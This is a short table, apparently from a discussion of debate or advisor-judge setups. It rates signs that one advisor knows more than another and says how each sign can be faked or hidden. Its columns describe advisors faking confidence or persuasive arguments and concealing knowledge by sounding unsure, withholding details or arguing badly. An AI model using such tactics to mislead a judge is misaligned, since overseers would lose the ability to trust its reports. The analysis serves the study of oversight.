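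| Sign | Strength as evidence of greater knowledge | Can an ignorant advisor fake it? | Can a better-informed advisor hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Moderate if the advisors share the judge's aims, weak if they want to win | Yes, at no cost | Yes, by sounding unsure |
| Details the judge can check | Strong when the judge has verified them, weak when they are missing | Only by guessing, or if the judge doesn't check | Yes, by leaving them out |
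| Consistency under questioning | Weak alone, stronger if each question has a known chance of exposing a false claim | Yes, unless the judge compares the answers with outside records | Yes, by answering as if it had seen less |
| Holding a position while the other advisor moves | Moderate if both are honest and know who has seen more, otherwise weak | Yes, by refusing to move | Yes, by giving way |
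| Persuasive argument | Weak, and sometimes misleading | Yes, if it argues well | Yes, by arguing badly |
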